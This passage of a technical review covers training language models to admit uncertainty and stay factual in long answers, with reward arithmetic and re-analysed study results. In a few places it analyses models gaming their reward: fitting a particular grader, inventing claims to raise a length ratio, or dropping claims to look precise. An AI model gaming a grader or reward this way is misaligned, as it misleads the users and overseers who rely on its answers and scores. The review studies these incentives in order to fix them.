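### How much of the short training carries over

Short training made both models much more willing to admit ignorance in short answers, but had far less effect on their paragraphs. Llama's transfer ratio for the unknown-to-uncertain rate was 0.34, as calculated earlier. The same calculation for Mistral gives

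$$\frac{10.8 - 2.2}{45.8 - 3.5} \approx 0.20$$

Even Llama's modest gain didn't require training. When Yang and colleagues put ten hand-written examples of long answers that admit ignorance into the prompt, the untrained Llama marked 12.5% of unknown facts as uncertain, nearly as many as after training on tens of thousands of short examples.

The ratio for Mistral may be too high, because the 10.8% looks like a misprint. Expression accuracy is a weighted average of the two rates:

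$$\text{EA} = k \times \text{KCR} + (1-k) \times \text{UUR}$$

where $k$ is the share of facts the model knows. Solving for $k$ gives 58–59% for the untrained Mistral and for every other result of its trained copies, but 53% for Short-DPO on long answers. A rate of 1.08% instead of 10.8% would restore the usual value. It would also explain why this copy still stated 79.5% of its known facts correctly, slightly more than before training. If so, Mistral's transfer ratio is about −0.03, and the short training had no useful effect on its paragraphs.

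The paper's discussion gives a very different result for Llama, reporting that after Short-DPO it was uncertain about 40.1% of facts in both short and long answers. The results table rules this out. About 61.5% of the facts were known to Llama, and in long answers it marked 13.4% of the remaining 38.5% as uncertain, which is 5.2% of all facts. According to the table's uncertain accuracy, these unknown facts were 48.4% of all the facts it marked as uncertain. Llama therefore expressed doubt about roughly 11% of all facts in long answers, and the overlap with short answers can't be larger than that. The table's figures for Llama also agree with each other, so 0.34 is more reliable.

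A reinforcement learning study by Peking University and Xiaomi did find that abstention spread to biographies, but its training data included long answers.

### The cost of training on long answers

Long-DPO barely changed Llama's expression accuracy on long answers because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Llama handled more unknown facts properly, which added 15.2 points ($0.385 \times 39.6$), but it stated fewer known facts correctly, which subtracted 14.8 points ($0.615 \times 24.0$). Mistral had a net gain of 5.1 points.

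Not all of the lost facts turned into admissions of doubt. The table implies that the share of known facts that Llama marked as uncertain in long answers rose from about 1% to 17%, while the share that GPT-4o graded as wrong rose from about 17% to 25%. Some of these new errors may be omissions, because UNCLE counts a fact as wrong if the paragraph leaves it out, and LoGU's examples teach a model to leave out some of the facts it gets wrong.

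This would also help explain why the same procedure looks so much better in LoGU's own tests. A model asked for an open-ended biography can raise its precision by leaving out doubtful facts. UNCLE's paragraphs have to cover specified facts, so leaving one out counts against the model as much as getting it wrong. Of the facts that Llama either stated with certainty or left out, it got 58.0% right before Long-DPO and 51.5% after.

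The omission rule may also hide some behaviour transfer. If training on short questions taught Llama to leave out facts it was unsure of, UNCLE would count those omissions as errors rather than as caution. Counting omissions separately would show whether this happened.

The training labels are another reason for the lost facts. Short-DPO trains a model to abstain unless it answers a question correctly ten times out of ten, while UNCLE counts a fact as known if the model is right at least once in five attempts. A model that is right half the time has a 0.1% chance of meeting the first standard and a 97% chance of meeting the second, so Short-DPO almost always trains it to abstain and UNCLE almost always penalises it for abstaining. The labels for Long-DPO come from errors in the model's long answers. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models often get a fact wrong in a long answer that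 they state correctly in a short one, so LoGU can teach a model to express doubt about facts it could have given if asked directly.

### Does long training help short answers?

Yang and colleagues conclude that training on long answers benefits short ones, but not the reverse. The results for both models are consistent with this. Long-DPO raised expression accuracy on short answers by 9.2 points for Llama and 7.0 for Mistral, while Short-DPO changed it on long answers by −0.2 points for Llama and 0.1 for Mistral.

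Long training is not necessarily better for short answers, however. On Mistral, Short-DPO reached an expression accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 60.8% for Long-DPO. On Llama, Long-DPO was ahead by only 1.3 points, and it cut the share of known facts that the model stated correctly to 61.0%, compared with 79.5% after Short-DPO. A user who mostly asks questions that the model can answer would be better off with the Short-DPO model.

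Mixed training gave the best expression accuracy on long answers for both models. On short answers, it nearly matched Short-DPO for Llama but was the least accurate of the three for Mistral. Developers who want both short and long answers would do better to include long examples in training than to rely on transfer from short ones, though the best mixture seems to depend on the model.

### Confidence scores after each sentence

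Admitting doubt is an all-or-nothing decision. A model can also state how likely it is to be right, and then the user can decide how much confidence is enough. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B to write a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. The main part of the reward is

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{f_i \log c_i + (1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

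where $n$ is the number of sentences, $c_i$ is the confidence in sentence $i$, scaled to between 0 and 1, and $f_i$ is the fact-checker's score for how correct it is. The constants $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ set the scale. For a completely false sentence, the logarithmic term is −0.69 at 50% confidence and −2.30 at 90%, so confident errors cost far more than uncertain ones.

This term also rewards confidence scores that match the true probability. If sentences of a certain kind are true 70% of the time, the term averages −0.61 when the model always gives them 70% confidence, −0.69 at 50% and −0.76 at 90%. The published code stretches the reward and adds a small bonus for correct sentences, so the confidence score that earns the most reward may differ somewhat from the true probability.

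In the GRPO version, a frozen copy of the original model checks each sentence against evidence, and training uses the reward directly. The DPO version compares two copies of the same text, a preferred one with scores that match the fact-checker's ratings and a rejected one with random scores that don't. Because the sentences are identical, DPO doesn't train the model to favour their errors, as it can when it compares different biographies.

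Zhang and colleagues trained the models on descriptions of people, places and other topics that users had asked chatbots about, then tested them on a separate set of biographies. When Llama rated its confidence in each sentence of a fixed text, the average squared error of its ratings fell from 20.9% to 8.5% with GRPO and 9.0% with DPO. The rank correlation between its confidence in the sentences and their correctness rose from about 0.01 to about 0.65 with either method. The models' own answers to prompts of the kind used in training stayed about as long and as accurate as before, so the better scores didn't come from writing less.

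The LoVeC study also tested whether behaviour learned on long answers transfers to the short questions in TriviaQA. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a correct answer a higher score than a wrong one, and guessing would give 50%. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Method for Llama 3 8B | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model states its confidence | 50.0% | 69.3% |
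| Agreement between sampled answers | 73.4% | 12.2% |
| LoVeC with SFT only | 56.3% | 2.0% |
| LoVeC with GRPO | 69.2% | 6.3% |
| LoVeC with DPO | 71.2% | 6.9% |
| Rewarding Doubt, trained on TriviaQA | 85.9% | 2.2% |

Training on long answers helped. With DPO, a single score separated right from wrong answers almost as well as sampling many answers and checking whether they agreed. LoVeC with DPO scored 21 points above guessing, compared with 36 for Rewarding Doubt, a reinforcement learning method for short answers, so Zhang and colleagues are generous in describing the results as closely approaching Rewarding Doubt. LoVeC was trained on 5,600 examples and Rewarding Doubt on 174,000, so the gap may not be due to answer length alone.

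The SFT-only copy shows why calibration error isn't enough by itself. A model that gives every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy has no calibration error, but users can't tell from its scores which answers are wrong.

Averaging confidence over a long answer can hide a similar problem. Suppose a biography has three correct claims and two wrong ones, and the model gives the correct claims 40% confidence and the wrong ones 90%. Its average confidence is 60%, which matches the share of claims that are correct, but a reader relying on the scores would trust the false claims more than the true ones. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures calibration for each atomic claim, and finds it poorer than for whole answers. The paper also proposes two ways of combining different confidence estimates to improve calibration.

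In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to write text that gives readers well-calibrated beliefs when they use it to answer related questions. The model writes its confidence into the prose, for example by saying that it is 70% sure. Collecting forecasts from people during training would be expensive, so the researchers used cheaper substitutes and brought in human readers for the evaluation. The trained model improved readers' calibration, and their answers were no less accurate than those of people who read text from strong baselines trained for factuality. The improvement carried over to scientific questions, and the model also made calibrated claims in biographies without further training. These results show transfer between topics and tasks, but they don't test transfer from short answers to long ones because the model wrote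 long answers throughout.

### Why does transfer work better from long to short?

Yang and colleagues suggest that training on long answers helps because expressing doubt about several facts in one text is harder than expressing doubt about one. On this view, a model that learns when to express doubt about each fact in a paragraph can also do so for a single fact. Two other explanations are that short and long answers express doubt in different formats, or that training on long answers makes the model more cautious in general.

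UNCLE's published measures can help separate these explanations, because they also imply how often each copy doubted facts that it knew. That rate is

$$\frac{1-k}{k} \times \text{UUR} \times \frac{1-\text{UA}}{\text{UA}}$$

where UA is uncertain accuracy. For Llama, the share of facts marked as uncertain was approximately:

| Training | Short, unknown | Short, known | Long, unknown | Long, known |
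|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Short-DPO | 39% | 14% | 13% | 9% |
| Mix-DPO | 38% | 15% | 34% | 17% |
| Long-DPO | 71% | 37% | 41% | 17% |

General caution explains part of the result. In short answers, the copy trained on long answers doubted far more unknown facts than the copy trained on short ones, but also more than twice as many known facts. The gap between the shares of unknown and known facts it doubted was still wider, at 35 points compared with 24. For Mistral, the gap was 19 points after training on long answers and 21 after training on short ones. Training on long answers therefore made Mistral more cautious in short answers, but no better at choosing what to doubt.

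However, a single threshold for caution can't explain the results of mixed training. If one threshold governed both formats, the mixed copy should fall between the short-trained and long-trained copies in short answers. Llama's mixed copy instead expressed doubt about roughly as many facts as the short-trained copy in short answers, and came close to the long-trained copy in long answers. Mistral's mixed copy marked fewer unknown facts as uncertain than either of the other copies in short answers, and more than either in long answers. Both models seem to have learned separately when to express uncertainty in each format.

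The short-trained Llama's results also suggest that the problem is format. It was almost three times as likely to express doubt about an unknown fact as a known one in short answers, but only about 1.5 times as likely in long ones. It can therefore use information about what it knows, but mostly fails to do so in a paragraph. Short-DPO taught it to replace an entire answer with one fixed sentence, which doesn't fit in the middle of a biography.

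Two studies of other models support this explanation, but only indirectly, because neither trained models to express doubt. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that self-evaluation works well on short questions because there is only one fact to doubt, whereas a single verdict on a long answer can't show which of its many claims is doubtful. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found that GPT-2 XL, a small model without alignment training, assigned much lower probability to invented history than to real history, but didn't express more uncertainty about unfamiliar questions. The study attributes this to the conventions of the training text.

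Long answers may also be difficult partly because a model's uncertainty is harder to detect in them. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) found that methods for estimating uncertainty worked worse on long answers than on TriviaQA's short answers. The methods improved when the researchers wrote separate questions about each claim and had the model answer them, which is close to turning the long task back into short ones.

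The results of both UNCLE and LoVeC fit the idea that long data contains the short task, but UNCLE's training sets also differ in amount of text and topic. They have equal numbers of examples, but the long examples contain more text and can each include several admissions of ignorance. LoGU's training texts introduce people and other subjects, while TriviaQA covers general trivia. UNCLE's short questions ask for details such as birth dates and company founders. In LoGU's tests on biographies, 39% of Llama's admissions concerned dates, so Long-DPO may have had more practice with the kinds of facts that UNCLE tests.

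A fairer experiment would turn each claim in LoGU's long texts into a short question. One copy of the model would learn to express doubt about the claim in an ordinary sentence, and another to give the fixed reply "I don't know". If the first copy then admitted ignorance more often when writing paragraphs, the format of the reply would be an important cause. If neither copy did, the model probably needs practice at expressing doubt while writing longer texts.

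Training a model to give LoVeC's confidence scores on single-sentence answers, then testing it on paragraphs, would also remove the problem of general caution. The scores have the same form in both settings, and AUROC depends only on how the model ranks its sentences by confidence, not on how confident it is overall. Zhang and colleagues tested only the reverse, training on paragraphs and testing on single-sentence answers.

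## How must factuality training change when answers get long?

A long answer such as a biography can't be checked against a single reference answer, because many different versions could be accurate. Developers who train models to write accurate long answers therefore need another way to check the claims, and a rule for combining dozens of results into one reward. That rule also affects how much the model writes.

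### When does abstaining pay?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train models on short and long answers together. For short answers, the reward was 1 for matching the reference, 0.1 for abstaining, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 if the scoring program couldn't find an answer in the reply.

A model with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average by answering and 0.1 by abstaining, so abstaining pays only when $p$ is below 10%. For any set of rewards, it pays when

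$$p < \frac{r_{\text{abstain}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{r_{\text{correct}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, used a much stricter rule for Llama 2 7B. A correct answer scored 2, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3, so the model should answer only if it has more than a 60% chance of being correct. The model abstained more often as the questions became less familiar. When an abstention also scored −3, this threshold fell to 0 and the model guessed instead.

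GRPO can amplify a small reward for abstaining because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of replies. Wang and colleagues' rule gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. If a group of eight replies contains one abstention and seven wrong answers, the mean reward is 0.0125, the standard deviation is about 0.033 and the abstention's advantage is about 2.6. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would also have an advantage of about 2.6. On questions that the model never gets right, training therefore encourages abstention as strongly as it would a rare correct answer.

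This may help explain why the models became cautious before they became more accurate. During the first 40 of 140 training steps, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B's hallucination rate on TriviaQA fell steeply while its accuracy barely rose, and most of the accuracy gain came later.

Wang and colleagues also trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. In a version of the training that scored only final answers, the model's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 18.8%, and its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2%. On SimpleQA, a set of much harder short questions, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0% and correct ones from 2.7% to 0.7%, so the model gave no answer to about 94% of the questions. Abstaining was usually the better choice, because before training the model had been right on fewer than 4% of the questions it attempted, well below the 10% threshold.

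### Why an all-or-nothing reward favours short answers

For long answers, Wang and colleagues used the reward

$$r = f - 0.2\,p_{\text{format}} - 0.2\,p_{\text{density}}$$

Here $f$ is 1 if a grading model marks every claim as supported, and 0 otherwise. The format penalty $p_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for garbled or repetitive text and 0 otherwise. The density penalty $p_{\text{density}}$ is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for one with some extra information, and 1 for one that only just answers the question.

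If each claim is correct with probability $q$, independently of the others, an answer with $n$ claims passes with probability $q^n$. At 90% per claim, an answer with 5 claims passes 59% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 12% of the time. The density penalty is too small to offset this difference, since a bare answer with 5 claims still earns $0.59 - 0.2 = 0.39$ on average, while a rich answer with 20 claims earns 0.12. The rich answer earns more only when per-claim accuracy is above about 98.4% or below about 73%. In the lower range, it earns more because both answers usually fail and the rich one avoids the density penalty.

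Real errors cluster in some answers, which weakens the effect. Before this training, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 22.6 claims per answer on LongFact, and 89.9% of them were correct. If errors were independent, about 9% of such answers would be free of mistakes, but 38% were. The model could write at length on the topics it answered without mistakes and keep the reward, but it still had a strong incentive to cut claims from the other 62% of answers.

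Other rules create different incentives. The table compares the average rewards for three answers: 5 claims that are each 90% likely to be correct, 20 such claims, and the same 5 claims followed by 15 that are each only 50% likely. The third answer resembles that of a model that keeps writing after it runs out of facts it can state reliably. The F1@100 values (the LongFact score with 100 desired facts) are approximate.

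| Reward | 5 good claims | 20 good claims | 5 good claims and 15 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if every claim is correct, otherwise 0 | 0.59 | 0.12 | about 0 |
| Share of claims that are correct | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 2 per correct claim, −3 per wrong claim | 7.5 | 30 | 0 |
| F1@100 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Rewarding the share of correct claims doesn't favor short or long answers when all claims are equally reliable, but a model can raise its score by leaving out claims it is less sure of. F1@100 instead rewards adding guesses. Adding 15 claims that each have a 50% chance of being correct to a short answer more than doubles its score.

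Only the reward of 2 for each correct claim and −3 for each wrong one encourages the model to add good claims without also encouraging guesses. Under this rule, a claim is worth adding when it is more than 60% likely to be correct, the same threshold as for short answers. To set the threshold at 90%, a developer would make the penalty for a wrong claim nine times the reward for a correct one.

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding each answer by the share of its claims that were supported. This gave slightly higher claim precision than the all-or-nothing reward, but the advantage was limited when they counted only fully correct answers, so they kept the all-or-nothing reward.

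### Training on short and long answers together

Wang and colleagues' training data included short questions from TriviaQA and two sets of maths problems. They deliberately made a quarter of the maths problems unanswerable. For long answers based on a supplied text, they took about 2,000 web pages of 32,000 to 80,000 characters and had a language model write one question about each.

The prompts for long answers from memory began as TriviaQA questions that MiMo answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts. A language model turned each into an open-ended question, using web search results that came with TriviaQA. For example, a question about who won the 2008 men's final at Wimbledon became a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname, "The King of Clay". The model being trained didn't see the search results, but the grading model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B,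 used them in place of a reference answer to check the answer's claims.

Both models write a reasoning trace before answering, so the researchers had to decide whether to score it. They compared three approaches:

- splitting the whole trace into claims and checking each one
- ignoring the trace and checking only the final answer
- having the model summarise its reasoning, then checking the summary

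Checking the whole trace took a lot of computation. It improved results on Facts Grounding, a test of long answers based on a supplied document, but worsened them on LongFact. Wang and colleagues suggest that the grading model mistook tentative ideas for false claims, even though the model being trained later corrected them. They left whole-trace checking out of their main experiments.

The next table gives the main results for answers from memory, with 100 prompts from each test. The counts of correct and wrong claims per answer come from multiplying the reported precision by the reported number of claims.

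| Model and training | FActScore precision | Correct | Wrong | LongFact precision | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, before | 19.1% | 3.8 | 15.9 | 84.7% | 19.7 | 3.6 |
| MiMo, trace ignored | 32.7% | 3.1 | 6.5 | 90.5% | 14.4 | 1.5 |
| MiMo, trace summarised | 27.2% | 3.1 | 8.2 | 91.2% | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3, before | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 | 89.9% | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3, trace ignored | 52.2% | 2.7 | 2.5 | 96.2% | 10.8 | 0.4 |
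| Qwen3, trace summarised | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 | 97.3% | 14.3 | 0.4 |

Precision rose in every case, so the method of training for factual accuracy carries over to long answers when a grading model replaces the reference. But the models also wrote much less. When training ignored the trace, Qwen3 went from 16.6 claims per biography to 5.2 and gave readers fewer correct facts than before.

After training with summarised traces, Qwen3 stated more correct facts in its biographies than before. No other combination of model, trace method and test showed this increase, including those on Facts Grounding. MiMo's biographies had lower precision when the trace was summarised than when it was ignored, so Qwen3's result is weak evidence that summaries help in general.

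In Wang and colleagues' main results, training without any supervision of the trace raised the share of fully supported answers on Facts Grounding from 35.0% to 82.3% for MiMo and from 47.1% to 82.4% for Qwen3. With summaries, the share reached 79.4% for both. These results don't support one of their reasons for preferring summaries, which is that they found only marginal gains on this test when training ignored the trace. GPT-OSS-120B graded answers both during training and on this test, so the models may have partly learned to produce what that particular grader scores highly. A different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers that the models gave from memory.

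### Did abstention spread from short answers to long ones?

Wang and colleagues conclude that caution learned on short questions generalised to long answers. When they read the biographies, they found that the trained Qwen3 had declined to write roughly 30% of them and MiMo roughly 20%.

These replies complicate the results, because an answer with no claims counts as fully correct. The share of fully correct biographies rose from 5% to 44% for Qwen3, but up to 30 points of that may be biographies it didn't write. The declined biographies also lower the average length. If they contained no claims, the biographies the model wrote after training with the trace ignored averaged about 7.4 claims, compared with 5.2 across all replies.

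The experiment can't show whether the short or the long questions caused this caution, because every trained model learned from both. Training on the long questions may even have rewarded abstention more than training on the short ones did. The published instructions tell the grading model to pass an answer if every sentence is either supported or needs no support, and they count disclaimers as needing none. If the researchers applied this rule as written, a long answer that only admitted ignorance would score at least 0.8, compared with 0.1 for abstaining on a short question. It would also score higher than a bare answer with a single claim that is 90% likely to be correct, which averages 0.7. Training one copy of the model on only the short questions and another on only the long ones would show which questions caused the caution.

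Another experiment by Wang and colleagues makes broad generalisation seem less likely. Half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable, but none of the test prompts did. In the test, the model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell to zero. This is probably because GRPO can only strengthen replies that the model already produces sometimes. If the model never abstained without the instruction, training on prompts that lacked it had no abstentions to reward. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before a user's messages.

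### Attempts to keep answers informative

Besides the density penalty, Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to stop the models from writing too little. In one, a grading model compared each new answer with one from the model before training, and rewarded the new answer if it was more informative. The number of claims hardly rose. The researchers suggest that the older answers contained so many errors that the grading model rated the shorter ones higher, even though it was supposed to ignore accuracy.

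The other method rewarded the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the older one, capped at 1. This made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods on Facts Grounding, LongFact and FActScore. The ratio counts wrong claims as well as correct ones, so a model can raise it by making things up. Counting only supported claims would remove that incentive.

### Can short questions train faithful long answers?

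Summaries and answers based on documents need to be faithful, meaning they state only what the supplied text supports. Faithfulness differs from factual accuracy because the text may be wrong. Training for faithfulness is easier to set up, because researchers can write the text themselves and know what it contains.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues developed CANOE, a method that uses only short reference answers. They started with facts from Wikidata, such as Super Mario's country of origin, and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question about each. The reference answer, in this case "Japan", came directly from the database. Some of their 10,000 examples required the model to combine up to four facts, and some mixed passages on different subjects. Others contained false facts, so that the model couldn't answer correctly from memory.

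The model writes a reasoning trace, then a long answer in full sentences, then a short answer of a few words. Dual-GRPO, their version of GRPO, adds up three rewards of 0 or 1:

- an accuracy reward if the short answer matches the reference
- a proxy reward if the model can find the correct short answer when it sees the long answer in place of the original passage
- a format reward if the reply has the required parts

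The proxy reward needs no grading model, but it checks only whether the long answer contains the one fact in question. If the model wrote that Super Mario came from Japan and added a false date, it would still get the full reward. The "long" answer in the training examples can also be a single sentence, such as "Super Mario originated from Japan."

Even so, faithfulness improved on much longer tasks. Si and colleagues tested the models on summarising news articles, simplifying text and answering questions at length from documents. They counted an answer as faithful only if a checker found that the source supported every statement in it. The table gives the average share of faithful answers across the three tasks.

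| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 60.8% |
| SFT on CANOE's short answers | 63.9% | 54.6% |
| DPO on faithful and unfaithful short answers | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| Preference training on summaries | 70.1% | 67.8% |
| CANOE | 74.6% | 74.6% |

Ordinary training on short answers either had little effect on long ones or made them less faithful. Preference training on summaries did better, and CANOE did best for both models. This comparison is stronger evidence about transfer than Wang and colleagues' results because it tests the same models after training on answers of different lengths. But the training examples also differed between methods, so length may not explain all of the difference.

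The failure was worse when Si and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to CANOE's short questions. Llama's accuracy on short tasks rose from 51.9% to 66.6%, but the model could no longer write long answers. Asked to summarise an article about the business of comedy clubs, it replied "Comedy clubs." GPT-4o's average rating of its long answers fell from 64.3 to 23.5. Si and colleagues didn't report a faithfulness score for this version because phrases copied from the source could pass the check. With Dual-GRPO, the average rating rose to 79.7.

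CANOE's gains on short tasks still carried over only partly to long answers. With the full method, Llama's accuracy on the short tasks rose by 21.2 points and its share of faithful long answers rose by 8.0 points, a transfer ratio of 0.38. Each harder type of training example contributed to the gain on long answers. Replacing the false passages with true ones lowered the final share of faithful long answers from 74.6% to 69.7%, and replacing the examples that required several facts lowered it to 71.7%.

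Si and colleagues report that the models they trained with CANOE outperformed GPT-4o, a model from 2024, across 11 tasks. That lead came from the short tasks. On the three long tasks, GPT-4o was more faithful than CANOE's Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on all three and its Qwen2.5 14B on two. Exact matching also exaggerates the improvement on short tasks, because it counts a correct answer as wrong if the model puts it in a full sentence. On one set of factual questions, Llama's exact-match score rose by 71.3 points, but the share of replies that contained the correct answer rose by only 25.6 points.

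### What can replace the reference answer?

CANOE works when the needed facts are in a supplied text. For answers from memory, the check has to come from somewhere else.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues compared checking claims against Wikipedia with measuring how consistently the model answered when asked about the same claim repeatedly. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write ten biographies of each of 296 people, then used the scores from these checks to build preference pairs for DPO.

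Training with Wikipedia as the check raised the number of correct claims in Llama 2 7B's biographies from 12.2 after SFT to 17.1, and reduced the number of wrong ones from 5.2 to 2.0. Training with consistency as the check reduced wrong claims almost as much, to 2.1, but correct claims also fell slightly, to 11.3. Consistency was less reliable for medical questions, where the older Llama 1 7B made more errors after this training than before. A model that has high confidence in a false claim will give the same wrong answer every time, so a consistency check can't detect the error.

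In 2024, Kang and colleagues trained a separate reward model to estimate the accuracy of long answers. They considered the FActScore checker too slow and expensive to use throughout reinforcement learning, so they used it only to label the reward model's training examples. Each correct fact added 2 points and each wrong one subtracted 3.

Reward models can also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects. In experiments with short answers, Kang and colleagues found that a model's replies to unfamiliar questions resemble the replies it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. When they labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", the model gave that answer more often as questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels to random questions instead, how often the model said "I don't know" didn't depend on familiarity.

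The same effect can make a reward model give scores that are too high. Kang and colleagues based theirs on Llama 2 7B and first trained it on texts by GPT-3.5. Such texts can include correct facts that Llama hasn't learned, so the reward model learns to give high scores to claims it can't evaluate. Reinforcement learning then rewards the writing model for inventing such claims.

To prevent this, the researchers trained a more cautious reward model on texts by Llama 2 7B itself. Most of Llama's claims about unfamiliar subjects are wrong, so this reward model learned to give such claims low scores. The share of correct claims in biographies was 47% after SFT, 53% after training with the generous reward model and 64% with the cautious one. For plots of films and books, it was 45%, 54% and 80%. Training with the cautious reward model did not reduce the number of correct facts.

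*FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) scored each sentence as well as the whole answer, to avoid reinforcing the errors in an otherwise good answer. It used KTO, which learns from single answers labeled good or bad instead of from compared pairs, so it can also learn from labels on single sentences, given the text before them. GPT-3.5 checked the claims against Wikipedia passages. A sentence was labeled good only if all its claims were supported, while a whole answer was labeled good if its F1@100 was above 0.75. Even an answer without errors needs more than 60 claims to score that high.

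This combination made answers much longer, raising Gemma 2B's output on LongFact from 66.8 to 135.1 claims per answer, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Correct claims per answer therefore rose from about 52 to 108, but wrong ones rose from about 15 to 28. With one round of training, removing the sentence-level objective lowered precision from 78.4% to 73.3%. Huang and Chen could also shift the balance between precision and content by changing the mix of training labels that rewarded each.

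### Filtering by what the model believes

Another approach uses the model's internal activity to judge its claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning (2025)* sampled texts from a model, removed the claims that a probe predicted were false, and trained the model by SFT on the rest. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. It still depends on references, because its training labels came from checking claims against Wikipedia. But for biographies it needed labels for only 250 people, while the main training set covered about 7,200.

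For Mistral 7B, claim precision in biographies rose from 29.6% to 76.6%. Removing claims that Wikipedia didn't support made the training texts more accurate, but gave a precision of 69.5%. Training on Wikipedia text gave only 54.9%. This fits Kang and colleagues' explanation that training on a true fact the model doesn't know can teach it to state things it doesn't know.

The filter also cut Mistral's biographies from 63.1 claims to 10.5, and the model declined to write 29% of them. The biographies it did write contained roughly 8 correct claims each, down from 19 before training, and 2 or 3 wrong ones, down from about 44. A reader who wanted a reliable summary would be better off, but one looking for a particular detail would often not find it.

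Some of this caution carried over to other subjects. When the researchers trained Mistral only on plots, its precision in biographies was 68.6%, not far below the result of training on biographies, but it declined to write 44.5% of them.

To test how much of the improvement came from brevity alone, the researchers removed claims at random until the training texts were about as short as the filtered ones. Mistral's precision still rose to 53.4%, a gain half as large as the one from the belief filter. Random removal also gave about half of the filter's gain for biographies by Gemma 7B, and about a third for those by Llama 2 7B.

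The random version still used some information about the facts, however. It limited the claims about each person to the smallest number that survived in any of the four main versions of the training data, two of which used the probe. People the model knew little about could therefore get shorter texts or a refusal message, which may have taught the model when to be cautious. Applying the same limit to everyone, without refusal messages, would give a better estimate of the effect of brevity alone.

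## Do steering vectors and hallucination detectors built on short answers work on long ones?

When a model learns to admit ignorance in short answers but not in biographies, it may lack a usable internal signal of uncertainty while writing prose, or it may have one that isn't reflected in its answer. Tools that work on a model's internal activity can help distinguish these cases. A hallucination probe checks that activity for signs of error, while a steering vector alters it to make a behaviour more or less common. If a tool built on short answers also works on long ones, the two formats share at least part of an internal signal. The SLAQ study found little internal overlap between the formats, so this transfer isn't guaranteed.

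### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, there are 32 layers and each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies every number in one of these lists by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the list of activations for token $i$, $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, so the model itself stays the same.

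Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect false entities (names, dates and citations). Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labelled each entity in a model's answers as supported or not. The probes learned to give high scores to tokens in unsupported entities. An entity's score is the score of its highest-scoring token, because only part of a phrase may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". To test the labels, the researchers inserted errors into Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

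They measured the probes by AUC (called AUROC in the LoVeC results), which here is the chance that a false entity scores higher than a true one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose two false entities score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The false entity scores higher in five of the six pairs that match a false entity with a true one, so the AUC is 0.83.

### Training probes on short or long text

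Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B on either short TriviaQA answers or long answers to LongFact prompts, varied the amount of training data, and tested every probe on both kinds of answer. On short answers, the probes trained on long text scored less than 0.05 AUC below those trained on short text. On long answers, the probes trained on short text scored about 0.10 below those trained on long text, and adding more short examples did not narrow the gap.

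The main linear probe, trained on a mixture of long and short text, had an AUC of 0.85 on LongFact. If the probe trained only on long text did about as well, the one trained only on short text scored about 0.75. A score of 0.75 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and would preserve about 70% of the long-text probe's lead over chance. But it is no better than two measures that need no training. Perplexity, which is high when the model gave its own words a low probability, scored 0.76, and entropy, which is high when the model spread its probability over many possible next words, scored 0.74.

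Probes, too, transfer better from long answers to short ones than the reverse, as in the UNCLE study of abstention. The cause here can't be a fixed reply that doesn't fit inside a paragraph, because a probe doesn't generate text. Obeso and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to differences in the data. A TriviaQA example has one labelled entity while a long answer has many, and LongFact covers different subjects from TriviaQA. Training a probe on short questions about LongFact's subjects would show how much of the gap comes from format.

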